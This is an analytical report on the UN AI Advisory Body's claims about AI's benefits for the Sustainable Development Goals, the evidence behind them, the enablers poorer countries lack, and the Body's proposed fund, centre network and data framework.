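# The UN AI Advisory Body on AI Opportunities and the Sustainable Development Goals

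## What the Advisory Body said AI could do for the Goals, and on what evidence

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 experts to the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) to advise on the international governance of AI. They came from 33 countries, and Guterres chose them from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a state or an employer. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

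*New UN Advisory Body aims to harness AI for the common good*, a UN News article, lists three parts of the Advisory Body's brief, which were the international governance of AI, a shared understanding of its risks, and the opportunities and "enablers" that would let AI speed up the Sustainable Development Goals. Enablers are things a country must have before it can benefit from AI, such as computing power or trained people. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 aims, divided into 169 targets, that UN members adopted in 2015 and mean to reach by 2030. They include an end to extreme poverty, good schooling, gender equality and action on climate change. Progress had stalled by 2023, and at the body's launch Guterres said AI "could supercharge" the effort.

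The Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. The reports deal mostly with the design of international institutions. Their passages on development are shorter but important, because the case for spending public money on AI in poor countries assumes that AI can do a lot for those countries.

### Five kinds of opportunity

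In its interim report, the Advisory Body wrote that a key measure of success would be how far AI technologies help to achieve the SDGs. It then sorted the potential benefits of AI into five kinds.

The Advisory Body said AI could help people directly, through virtual assistants for those with limited sight or speech, machine translation in over a hundred languages, and tutoring apps. It said AI could also benefit particular sectors, chiefly farming, health, education, environmental protection and disaster response, with examples including flood warnings that cover more than 80 countries and maternal care in sub-Saharan Africa. In science, it cited tools that predict protein structures, which over a million researchers were then using, along with earlier cancer diagnosis and plasma control in fusion reactors. It expected the public sector to use AI where markets have failed, for instance to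 forecast extreme weather or monitor biodiversity. It thought the UN itself could use AI to follow developing crises, predict food shortages and measure progress on the Goals.

The numbers in that list all measure reach, such as how many countries have flood warnings or how many researchers are counted. They don't measure how many households moved to higher ground in time or how many patients got a new drug.

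The interim report has one longer worked example, on climate change (SDG 13). It proposes pooling satellite images, sensor readings and reports from residents, feeding them to predictive models, and using the predictions to decide where money and effort should go. The Advisory Body gave four "early promises". City authorities could use live maps of storm flooding to decide which drains and sewers to rebuild. A public database could turn companies' net-zero reporting from an annual formality into a continuously updated record. Climate models combined with data on how people move around cities could give earlier warning of disasters. Better modelling could also cut the cost of research into carbon removal, where uncertainty puts off early investors. The report then lists six things that would first have to change, including unrepresentative data and the lack of finance, and notes that AI itself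 consumes energy and water. The example names no specific system and gives no figures for emissions avoided or lives saved.

### Missed use

The Advisory Body warned about "missed uses" of AI as well as misuse. It defined missed uses as failing to take up and share AI's benefits "out of an excess of caution", and gave schooling as its example. An AI tutor may raise fair concerns about children's privacy and teachers' authority, but hundreds of millions of students have no good educational resources, and keeping the tutor out would leave them without any. The Advisory Body therefore listed "under-/overuse of AI" under the economy in its table of risks, next to the concentration of power and technological dependency.

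The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. An official who compares a flawed tool with a perfect one will always reject it, so the useful comparison is with what people have now. But the definition changed between the two reports. In the final report, the Advisory Body attributed missed uses to a lack of trust or to missing enablers, such as gaps in capacity and ineffective governance, and no longer mentioned excess caution. That changes the remedy, because governments can respond to excess caution by being less cautious, but somebody has to pay for missing computers and skills.

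On either definition, a missed use is a loss only if the use would have worked. Pupils lose nothing when a ministry turns down a useless tutoring app. Treating a missed use as a loss therefore depends on evidence of benefit.

### Two boxes and a footnote

For the final report, the Advisory Body dropped the five-part list and wrote one box on science and another on the economy. The science box has the best-supported claim in either report, which is about AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins. More than 2 million scientists in over 190 countries have used the open database of these predictions, many of them in work on neglected diseases. In the same box, the Advisory Body conceded that some current claims for AI in science "might be hyped".

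The box on the economy is more loosely sourced. The Advisory Body wrote there that generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) is breaking the usual pattern of slow adoption, that experts expect its transformative effects within the decade, and that it could raise productivity in firms of every size, in both rich and poor countries. For the productivity claim, it cited an article that Manyika, the co-chair, wrote with the economist Michael Spence for *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023. The article is an essay about the future, and Manyika was a senior executive at a company that sells AI, though citing it was not improper. The Advisory Body also warned in the box that AI could close off the old route to growth through exports, that poorer countries have less capacity to exploit AI, and that women may face a higher risk of losing their jobs in some sectors.

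In a footnote to its opening sentences on AI's potential, the Advisory Body asked for "rigorous assessment by domain experts" of claims about AI's benefits, and for a weighing of trade-offs and alternatives. Later in the report it warned that AI tools designed by people who know little about the field often work only on a computer and fail in real development settings. These are good standards for judging the Advisory Body's own evidence on the Goals, which was mainly a count of published studies and a survey.

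### The 134 targets

In its box on AI and the SDGs, the Advisory Body wrote that a "2023 review of relevant evidence" had argued that AI may act as an enabler on 134 targets, or 79 per cent of the total. A note under the box adds that, according to the same study, AI may have a negative effect on 59 targets (35 per cent). The reference in the note dates the study to January 2020, not 2023.

The study is *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, which Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2020. Its abstract gives both counts in a single sentence. The paper came out almost three years before ChatGPT, and its typical examples are satellite images that help to locate poverty, algorithms that spot oil spills, and electricity grids that match demand to sun and wind. Someone who takes it for a review from 2023 will wrongly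 suppose that it covers the generative systems in the economy box. One of its ten authors, Virginia Dignum, was a member of the Advisory Body, which makes the slip harder to understand.

Vinuesa and colleagues arrived at 134 by checking, for every target, whether there was published evidence of AI acting as an enabler or an inhibitor. They served as the experts themselves. One or more of them searched the literature for each Goal, and in some cases others added to the analysis. An author who had taken no part in it then reviewed the result, and they discussed it until they agreed. They accepted studies of real applications, laboratory work, reports from bodies such as the UN, and documented commercial products, but not conjecture or press coverage. One published study was enough to link AI to a target, although they cite several for nearly all targets.

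The figure of 134 is therefore the number of targets for which these ten people found at least one acceptable publication pointing to a benefit. It does not measure how large or likely the benefit is, and a prototype tried on a small dataset counts as much as a national programme. The two counts add up to 193, but there are only 169 targets, so at least 24 must appear in both. Target 1.1, on ending extreme poverty, is one of these, because AI can help to find poor areas from the air but can also raise the qualifications that jobs demand. The totals also depend on judgement. The preprint of *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (2019) gave counts of 128 and 58.

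Vinuesa and colleagues knew that a bare count treats strong and weak studies alike, so they did a second calculation. They graded each reference from A to D:

- A, worth 1: sophisticated tools and data on the particular issue, with results that could generalise.
- B, worth 0.75: data on the issue, but of limited generality.
- C, worth 0.5: anecdotal or qualitative work.
- D, worth 0.25: theory or speculation.

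Each target's scores for benefit and harm were then based on the highest-graded study on each side. A target with one B study showing a benefit, and an A study and a D study showing harm, would score 0.75 for benefit and 1 for harm. With this scoring, the positive share fell from 79 to 71 per cent and the negative share from 35 to 23 per cent.

The evidence of harm shrank by a third and the evidence of benefit by only a tenth, but the authors gave three reasons why the evidence might understate harm. They thought the quantitative methods usual in AI research might favour positive results, they expected researchers and companies to prefer publishing successes, and they noted that harms can take longer to appear than most studies last. Their caution is clearest on the environmental Goals, where they found a possible benefit for 93 per cent of targets. They had no strong evidence for the harms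 they identified on any of these targets, and they took this as a reason for more research.

Two other remarks in the paper matter more for poor countries than the headline count. A significant share of the positive studies relied on laboratory work, limited datasets or prototypes, and the search found only a handful of cases in which anyone had applied AI to an SDG problem in a country without strong AI research. The paper is useful as a survey of what academics had written by 2019, but it is too weak as evidence of how much AI could do for the Goals, which is how the Advisory Body used it.

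### What 120 experts expected

The other piece of evidence was the opportunity scan, a survey that the office of the UN's technology envoy ran for the Advisory Body from 9 to 21 August 2024. The office invited over 1,000 people, mostly through its own and the Advisory Body's networks, and about 120 from 38 countries replied. Roughly half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States. The final report came out the next month, so the answers can't have had much influence on its recommendations.

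The questions covered only benefits, and a separate survey in May covered harms. Respondents rated AI's effect from 1 (no positive impact) to 5 (transformative positive impact), so someone convinced that AI would make inequality worse could only choose 1.

Forty-six per cent of respondents thought AI would probably have a major positive impact on the SDGs within three years in high- and upper-middle-income countries. For lower-middle- and low-income countries, 21 per cent thought so, and about four in ten thought such an impact was at least ten years away. Only the 78 respondents who said they had specific knowledge of the poorer countries were asked about them, so the 21 per cent represents at most about sixteen people. Expectations for science were much higher for the richer group of countries, with seven in ten respondents expecting a major impact within three years.

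A second set of questions covered 14 of the Goals one at a time. The averages below compare the impact respondents already knew of with the impact they expected over the next three years.

| Area | Richer countries, so far | Richer countries, next three years | Poorer countries, so far | Poorer countries, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific discovery | 3.31 | 3.25 | 2.08 | 2.29 |
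| Economic activity | 3.00 | 2.96 | 2.17 | 2.40 |
| Health (SDG 3) | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.15 | 2.09 |
| Education (SDG 4) | 2.42 | 2.67 | 2.09 | 2.11 |
| Gender equality (SDG 5) | 1.49 | 1.60 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Reduced inequalities (SDG 10) | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.47 |

Health and education ranked highest among the Goals, with 20 to 25 per cent of respondents expecting AI to have a major or transformative impact on them in richer countries. Gender equality and inequality ranked lowest, and about two in three respondents expected no positive impact on reducing inequalities. The Advisory Body drew attention to these rankings, but the average ratings were low. On a scale where 2 means a minor positive impact and 3 a positive one, even health in richer countries averaged below 3. For poorer countries, every Goal except health and education averaged below 2.

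The expected figures also differ little from those for impact so far, and for health in poorer countries the expected figure is slightly lower. Small differences mean little, because one question asked about known examples and the other about expectations, and the number of answers varies by item. Still, on average the respondents did not expect AI to supercharge anything by 2027, even though they had an interest in AI and the questions let them mention only its benefits.

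46 per cent of respondents expected a major impact on the SDGs as a whole, which is a little odd given that no single Goal got more than about a quarter. The Advisory Body noticed a similar mismatch for science and economic activity and thought the wording might explain it, since the question on timing asked only for a 50 per cent chance. It wrote that the results of the scan underline the "tentativeness" of AI's eventual contribution to the SDGs, and it attributed the gap between rich and poor countries partly to the enablers that poorer ones lack.

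### Stronger evidence since 2024

Better evidence has started to appear, though there is not much of it. *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, a systematic review from February 2026, offers a check on the count of 134 by looking at the AI that people actually use. Of the uses it covers, 44 per cent bear directly on industry and infrastructure (SDG 9), 27 per cent on health and 6 per cent on education. None bears directly on poverty, gender equality, clean water, clean energy or life on land. Vinuesa and colleagues had concluded that AI might help with every target under the Goals on poverty, water and energy. Part of the difference may come from how uses were classified, since a system that saves power in a factory could be counted under industry. Even so, a wide gap remains between what researchers had shown to be possible and what people had adopted.

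A randomized field trial has now tested an AI chatbot in schools in a low-income country. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, describes the experiment, which enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Half the classes were randomly assigned to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks leading questions and seldom gives answers. For eight weeks, students in these classes used it in half of their mathematics lessons, working in pairs on a shared tablet or computer. The teacher set the task and led a discussion afterwards. The other classes had ordinary lessons. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

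Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials in advance, lists 1,423 students with complete data, about four in five of those enrolled.

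*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), which announced the result for Google DeepMind, equated it with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning. The conversion implies that a typical school year in low- and middle-income countries adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, so the figure is strikingly large for eight weeks partly because students there usually learn so little in a year.

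The trial tested the devices, the work in pairs and the chatbot together. Only one group had them, though teachers in both groups had the same training. Google and Fab AI say the teachers were as essential as the software. Experiments elsewhere suggest that the structure around the tool matters a great deal. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes a trial with 95 undergraduates, which found a gain of 0.86 standard deviations when students had a framework for writing their prompts and almost none when they did not. In another of its trials, with 572 students learning some Esperanto, access to ChatGPT made no difference to exam scores, with or without brief guidance.

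In Sierra Leone, students with stronger initial mathematical skills benefited more. The benefit rose by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of initial skill. If the relationship is linear, the benefit was about 0.45 standard deviations for a student one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for a student one standard deviation below. So the best field evidence for AI under the education Goal also shows it widening the gap between students, which fits the low marks that the Advisory Body's experts gave AI on inequality.

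The Goals remain far off. According to the United Nations' *SDGs Report Key Messages 2026* (2026), 36 per cent of the 139 targets with trend data are on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent are moving too slowly, and 15 per cent have fallen below their 2015 levels. No gender equality target is on track. Two years earlier, the UN put only 17 per cent of targets on track, as Xinhua reported in *Only 17% of SDGs on track* (2024), but the newer figure includes moderate progress, so it does not mean that progress has doubled. *‘The World Knows What Must Be Done’* (Russell, 2026) reports that a separate count by the UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a research body, still puts fewer than one in five targets on track.

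These totals cannot show whether the Advisory Body's test of success has been met. Wars, debt and a 23 per cent fall in official aid in 2025 all affect them, and the United Nations does not separate out AI's effect, positive or negative. Its key messages mention AI once, among the things that governments have yet to harness.

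## What countries need before they can benefit: compute, data, talent, electricity and governance

The UN AI Advisory Body blamed missing enablers for part of the gap between rich and poor countries. It claimed that AI's benefits do not spread by themselves, because each use depends on several inputs that few countries hold. An app that diagnoses crop disease from a photograph needs pictures of local crops to learn from, a computer to run on, a phone signal, and somebody at the farmers' co-operative who can tell whether the advice is good. If one of these is missing, the farmer gets little from the app.

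The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which 40 experts wrote under a General Assembly mandate, describes a similar process. Economic results follow only after people gain access to a technology, organisations adopt it by changing how they work, and it spreads unevenly. In one of the report's examples, AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The screening saved the sight of thousands, but it worked alongside an existing care network that could treat the people it identified.

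The Advisory Body discussed enablers in paragraphs 17 to 20 of its interim report. It wrote that data, compute and talent drive the development of AI, and that only well-resourced states and large technology companies have all three. In the final report, it moved most of this discussion to a chapter called "Common benefits", which starts at paragraph 124 and treats each input separately.

The Advisory Body also scaled back its ambition. In 2023 it wrote that entrepreneurs in lagging regions "require and deserve" the ability to create their own AI. A year later, the Advisory Body thought it unrealistic to promise compute that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get. It aimed instead to put "a floor under the AI divide", the gap between those who can build and use AI and those who cannot.

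Hildegunn Kyvik Nordås (2024), in feedback on the interim report, objected that poor infrastructure and skills hold back developing countries in general, so AI is just one more reason to invest in both. Nordås also wanted a clearer distinction between developing AI and using it. The distinction matters because a country that only wants to use AI needs much less of every input below than one that wants to build it.

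### Talent

The Advisory Body wrote that a society's share in the benefits of AI depends "first and foremost" on people. It thought every country needs people who understand what AI can and cannot do and can apply it to local problems, mainly in the public sector but also in universities, companies and civil society. It did not think every country also needs computer scientists who can build models. Governments need people who understand AI whether they buy, borrow or build a system. For example, a health ministry that cannot test a diagnostic tool has to rely on the seller's claims about it.

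The Advisory Body gave no figure for the shortage of trained people, but it noted that a third of the world's workforce will be African within the first half of this century, which is a good reason to train people there. The Scientific Panel has some evidence from schools, where, as of 2024, around a third of teachers used AI and about 40 per cent had training in it. Teachers who did not use it most often cited a lack of knowledge and skills. The Panel also found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, so the shortage is not confined to poor countries.

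UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, ranks the United States first in readiness for frontier technologies even though it ranks 17th for skills, presumably because its strong research and finance make up for the gap. Poorer countries have fewer such strengths to offset a lack of skills, and they also lose people they have trained to better-paid jobs abroad.

### Compute

Developers need processing power, or compute, to train a model and to run it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites the scaling laws of AI, which describe how a model's performance improves as its training data and compute grow. This is why the leading developers keep buying chips, and why the Advisory Body called compute one of the biggest barriers to entry, including for small companies in rich countries.

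The UN AI Advisory Body wrote that none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models is in a developing country, and that only one African country appears in the top 300. It took these figures from the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

By the usual definitions of "developing", the claim about the top 100 is wrong. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2024), a machine needed 9.44 petaflops (9.44 quadrillion calculations a second) to enter the top 100 in June 2024, the last ranking before the final report. China's Sunway TaihuLight, which dates from 2016, runs at 93 petaflops and its Tianhe-2A at 61 (TOP500, November 2024). Pégaso, which the Brazilian oil company Petrobras started up in 2022, runs at 19. BNamericas' *Spotlight* ranks it 44th in November 2023 and 70th a year later, so it was also in the top 100 in June 2024.

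Saudi Arabia had three machines in the November 2024 top 100. It is a high-income country, and only some classifications count it as developing. China and Brazil are both middle-income countries. The Advisory Body counted China as a developing country in its own funding figures, although one could exclude it as a technological power, a reason that does not apply to Brazil. The claim is still wrong when limited to machines "capable of training large AI models", because Brazil's Pégaso has Nvidia A100 chips, which developers have used to train large language models.

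None of the top 100 supercomputers in November 2024 was in Africa, South Asia, or any low-income or lower-middle-income country. China, Brazil and Thailand had five in total, but two belonged to oil companies, so those two probably did little to help local start-ups.

The TOP500 is also a poor guide to AI. The Advisory Body acknowledged in a footnote that it was using the list as a proxy, since most of these clusters lack GPUs, the chips used to train most large models. In June 2024, only 194 of the 500 machines had accelerator chips of any kind. The list ranks machines by a test of high-precision arithmetic, whereas AI training can mostly use faster, less precise arithmetic. It also depends on what owners choose to submit. China's published figures may not reflect its real capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*.

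The proxy is now obviously weak. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists LineShine, in Shenzhen, as the world's fastest machine, and IT-Online reported that it runs only on general-purpose processors. By this measure, a developing country now leads the world in compute. But in 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent, according to the Scientific Panel. That last 10 per cent includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so the poorest countries can have very little of it.

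The location of hardware matters less for access than these figures suggest, because most developers rent compute through cloud services. A start-up in Nairobi can rent chips in Frankfurt if it can pay for them. But it can lose access if the supplier or a foreign government cuts it off, and the three largest cloud providers have over 60 per cent of the market. The Panel wrote of "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support" and said that countries increasingly need compute within their borders for autonomy and security.

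The Advisory Body pointed out that computers often stand idle, but this spare capacity is hard to use because different kinds of hardware do not work together easily and owners have to keep some of it free for urgent jobs such as weather forecasts.

### Data

The Advisory Body distinguished three problems with data. Misuse, the most familiar, includes companies infringing on people's privacy. Missed use is the failure to use data that already exist. Missing data are records that nobody has collected, a problem in large parts of the world.

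A model trained on few examples from a region is likely to work badly there. People without records such as birth certificates or bank transactions may also be unable to get credit or government benefits. Synthetic data, which a computer generates to stand in for real records, can only partly make up for what is missing.

For health, the Advisory Body wrote that around half of the leading datasets trace back to a dozen organisations, ten in North America, one in Europe and one in Asia. These organisations assembled the data, but their location does not establish whose health the data describe, since an American university may well study patients in Malawi. The Advisory Body gave no figure for agriculture, where a useful model has to combine data on climate, soil and crop management that often nobody has the means to collect.

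Language is another gap. The Scientific Panel estimates that over 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages now have the foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems, but developers have built and tested models for only a small fraction of all languages. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English.

In a country with weak privacy protection, collecting more data to fill gaps also creates more opportunities for misuse.

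### Electricity and internet access

The Advisory Body named technical expertise, compute and data as the three critical enablers. All three depend on electricity and an internet connection, which it called a prerequisite for taking part in AI. Data centres need both to run, and researchers need them to reach foreign datasets, colleagues and cloud tools. In its interim report, the Advisory Body cited an ITU estimate that more than 2.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023. It added that affordable devices, digital literacy and reliable power were also lacking.

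TOP500 lists the supercomputer Pégaso as using about 1 megawatt of power and El Capitan, the American machine that led the November 2024 ranking, as using almost 30. Someone who uses a chatbot on a phone needs hardly any electricity at home, because the computing happens in a data centre elsewhere. So a weak grid is a much greater obstacle to hosting AI than to using it, provided that people can charge their phones and get a signal.

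The Advisory Body also listed AI's energy consumption "at a time of climate crisis" as a risk, warned that AI may worsen climate change, and noted that there are few agreed standards on how much energy AI uses. Where electricity is scarce, a data centre leaves less power for homes and clinics unless somebody also builds more generating capacity.

### Governance

The Advisory Body argues that governance can help AI to spread. Investors follow profit, and a model that advises poor farmers in a minority language may never make any. Governments can change the incentives, for example by paying for such work. Good rules also build trust, and people may not use helpful tools they don't trust. Small companies told the Advisory Body that inconsistent standards raise the cost of doing business across borders. In its interim report, the Advisory Body suggested that collections of adaptable AI models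 could play the part that generic medicines play in health care.

On governance, the Advisory Body reported that 118 countries had joined none of seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. They included 48 of the 54 countries in the African group and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group. This shows a gap in who makes the rules. It is weaker evidence about who benefits from AI, because signing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, one of the seven, would not obviously bring a country better farming advice. The Scientific Panel gives a more relevant figure, that less than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

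Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* raises the more basic objection that UN bodies treat exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and do not propose to redistribute control over compute, data and talent. This objection applies less to the Panel, whose mandate rules out prescribing policy, than to a list of enablers, because a country can gain access to every enabler and still depend on a few foreign companies.

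### How experts ranked the barriers

The Advisory Body did not say in the text of its final report which input matters most. It put people "first and foremost", but also wrote that access to data might be the most important enabler of a flourishing AI economy. The only ranking comes from the opportunity scan, in which about 70 respondents with knowledge of poorer countries rated 13 barriers from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

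| Barrier for poorer countries | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Poorer technological or communications infrastructure | 4.46 |
| Less access to compute | 4.44 |
| Less ability to train people to develop new models | 4.38 |
| Less ability to keep trained people ("brain drain") | 4.37 |
| Less ability to train people to apply existing models | 4.30 |
| More difficulty collecting new data | 4.28 |
| Less access to existing datasets | 4.17 |
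| Less access to existing models | 3.93 |
| Less ability to combine fragmented data | 3.91 |
| Lack of partnership between domestic actors | 3.86 |
| Lack of partnership with regional or international actors | 3.80 |
| Lack of effective domestic policy | 3.77 |
| Lack of international governance or standards | 3.71 |

Infrastructure and compute rank highest, but the top six scores are within 0.2 points of each other, so their order means little with so few respondents. Physical, human and data shortages rank more clearly above partnerships and policy. Respondents also rated people who can develop new models slightly above people who can apply existing ones, although the Advisory Body had stressed the latter.

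The advisory body's own experts ranked international governance last among the barriers, even though it was the body's main subject, but 65 per cent still rated it important or very important. The question asked what makes things harder for poorer countries than for richer ones. Weak international rules affect both, so experts could rate governance low here and still value it highly overall. The list had no separate item for electricity or money, though both are obvious candidates.

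### Who gets the funding

According to a May 2024 McKinsey analysis used by the Advisory Body, organisations based in low- or middle-income countries received only 10 per cent of grants for AI projects that address the SDGs. They received 25 per cent of private capital for such projects, and over 90 per cent of that share went to China.

The grant figure covers mostly US foundations from 2018 to 2023, and classifies grants by where the recipient has its headquarters. A grant to a Boston charity for work in Uganda counts as American, so the 10 per cent probably understates how much of the work takes place in poorer countries. The figure is a better guide to who decides how to spend the money.

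The private figure comes from a sample of 9,000 companies. Companies in lower- or middle-income countries made up 20 per cent of the sample and received 25 per cent of the funding. Excluding China, they made up 7 per cent of the sample and received 3 per cent of the funding. US companies made up 36 per cent and received 54 per cent.

### Whether open-weight models change the order

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that others can download, run and adapt it. The Advisory Body noted in its interim report that open models might reduce the concentration of influence, but Nordås found its position on openness somewhat incoherent. The final report did not clear this up. The Advisory Body wrote that most open-source models are available through application programming interfaces, which let people send requests to a model on somebody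 else's computers, but that description fits closed models better than open ones.

Open weights help a country short of compute a good deal, because someone else has already paid for the training. A single three-month training run cost one company in the global South $70 million. Sensitive data can also stay in the country, and the developer cannot withdraw the model, as the Scientific Panel pointed out. The user must still pay to run the model and perhaps to fine-tune it, which means training it further on local examples, but this takes far less compute than training a model from scratch.

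Compute for training is probably no longer the scarcest input for countries that mainly want to use AI. People who can adapt and test a model, local data to adapt it with, and reliable power and internet connections now matter more, since a free model is little use without them. The scan is consistent with this, because respondents ranked access to existing models only eighth. But it did not separate compute for training from compute for running models, so it is inconclusive on this point.

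Downloadable models do little for countries that want to influence how AI develops. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models and those in China produced 35, compared with 13 in the rest of the world. A downloaded model comes with its developer's choices about languages and safeguards. Fine-tuning can weaken or remove those safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop misuse. A government that needs less compute because it downloads a model has to do more of the testing and monitoring itself, which takes skilled people it was already short of.

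## What the Advisory Body proposed to supply these needs, and what became of it

The UN AI Advisory Body looked to institutions outside AI for ways to get computing power, data and trained people to countries that lack them. Its interim report cited Gavi, an alliance that pools donors' money to vaccinate children in poor countries, as a short-term example of how to share benefits. For a more lasting solution, it cited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where member states jointly pay for machines that none of them would build alone.

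Gavi raises some of its money through bonds. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), António Guterres later suggested copying this arrangement for AI. Donor countries make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells investors bonds backed by these pledges, Gavi receives the cash at once, and the donors' later payments repay the investors. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years. But they only make pledged money available sooner, so a version for AI would still need governments willing to make binding commitments for a decade or more. AI is also more awkward to buy than vaccines, because chips go out of date quickly and somebody has to keep paying for power and staff.

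The Advisory Body imagined a "distributed-CERN", with facilities spread across many countries. The real CERN keeps its big machines in one place, and there is a similar case for concentration in AI, since developers train the largest models on thousands of closely connected chips. Small centres on different continents cannot easily replace one big centre for this training, but they can handle many small jobs, which are mostly what the Advisory Body ended up proposing.

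In its interim report, the Advisory Body listed seven functions for international AI governance. One was collaboration on talent, compute, datasets and open models for the SDGs, which would let independent academics, social entrepreneurs and civil society groups build and test their own models. Companies could help by publicly promising to use AI for the greater good. The Advisory Body thought capacity-building and joint research would take 12 to 24 months to set up, so both could have been in place by the end of 2025 if work had begun at once.

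### A network of centres

In the final report, the UN AI Advisory Body turned this function into three recommendations. Recommendation 4 was for a network of UN-affiliated centres, ideally at least one or two in each region, that would share trainers, computing time and training data. A research team in a country with few chips could book time on another centre's machines, use them to adapt a model to local conditions, and test it in a controlled setting called a "sandbox". The centres would also train public officials, offer online courses, and send promising people to universities or technology companies on fellowships.

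A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would match requests with centres, but the centres would keep their own equipment. The Advisory Body did not want the network to become "a concentrator of hardware, talent and data". It attached no budget to the recommendation. Some money would come from the proposed fund, and the hosts would presumably pay for the rest.

The evidence that training officials works is thin. In his 2025 report, Guterres wrote that over 87 per cent of graduates of a German government course for policymakers had implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. But no official implements a national strategy alone, and some of those countries would probably have adopted one without the course.

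### A fund with a limited aim

Recommendation 5 was a global fund for AI. Governments, companies and foundations would contribute money or help in kind, such as computing time, models and courses. A board drawn from governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies would run it with scientific advice. The fund would pay for:

- shared computing for developers whose countries cannot supply or buy it;
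- tools for testing models;
- solutions to safety and governance problems that many countries share;
- datasets and a library of models for work on the SDGs.

The Advisory Body argued that no existing global fund had the scale and mandate to meet these needs. It thought the UN's current funds had trouble raising private money, had little expertise in AI and could not always pay anyone outside the UN.

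The Advisory Body set the fund a modest aim, to put "a floor under the AI divide". This meant giving each region enough capacity to understand what AI can do, adapt models to local needs and join international projects. The fund would not guarantee access to advanced compute, and the Advisory Body added that "the answer may not always be more compute". This is a sensible target for a small fund, but the AI divide could widen even as the fund meets it, if the leading countries advance fast enough.

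In his 2025 report, Guterres suggested that companies could offer their services cheaply or without profit in return for access to new markets and potential recruits. Free cloud credits can be valuable to a university in Malawi, but companies also commonly use them to win customers. A university that builds its courses and software around one company's cloud may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out.

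### What the money would buy

The Advisory Body mentioned the $70 million, three-month training run in a footnote, and added that owning the chips would have cost many times less than renting them. This claim is hard to believe for a single run, because a buyer pays for years of use and a renter for three months. It is plausible if others use the chips for the rest of the hardware's life, which is an argument for shared facilities.

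Guterres suggested in July 2025 that a fund could start with $1 billion to $3 billion, enough for 14 to 42 such training runs if it paid for nothing else. He expected to concentrate on the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, which together number 92. An equal split would give each about $11 million to $33 million, less than half the price of one run, to cover training, data and computers over two to four years. He proposed starting with a smaller group, so the first recipients might get more.

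The Advisory Body wrote that "a relatively modest fund" could supply enough shared compute to train small and medium-sized models, for example to teach farmers in their own language. It never meant to buy frontier-style training runs. Developers could also fine-tune existing open models on local data, and would pay reasonable fees towards the running costs. The Advisory Body did not put a price on a small model, but fine-tuning needs so much less compute than a frontier-style run that a fraction of the money for one such run could support many local projects.

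Guterres described the goal with a five-tier scale of "AI maturity". Countries in tier 0 have little expertise, unreliable electricity and usually no AI strategy. In tier 1, universities or government institutes have basic computers, and the first pilots have begun in areas such as health and farming. The fund would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1. He gave no breakdown of the $1–3 billion, so it is hard to judge whether the money would be enough.

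### Rules for training data

Recommendation 6, a global AI data framework, mainly needed agreement. The Advisory Body described the market for training data as something of a "wild west", in which companies take what they can find or sign exclusive contracts for the rest. It proposed that a body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model laws for countries to adopt, begin work on common definitions, standards for recording where data came from, and model contracts for sharing data across borders. These did not have to be binding and would create no new data rights.

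One tool it had in mind was the data trust. Farmers' co-operatives in several countries could place their soil and harvest records with trustees and decide who may use them and for what. The trustees could let a developer train a crop model on the records but refuse an insurer that wanted them to set premiums. The farmers would keep their legal rights throughout.

A framework of this kind helps with existing data but does little for missing data, which people still have to collect. The Advisory Body expected the network and the fund to support the storage and analysis of shared data, so the practical side of recommendation 6 depended on both. It also acknowledged hearing in its consultations that, of the many earlier proposals for sharing data, "not many have materialized so far".

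### What governments agreed in 2024

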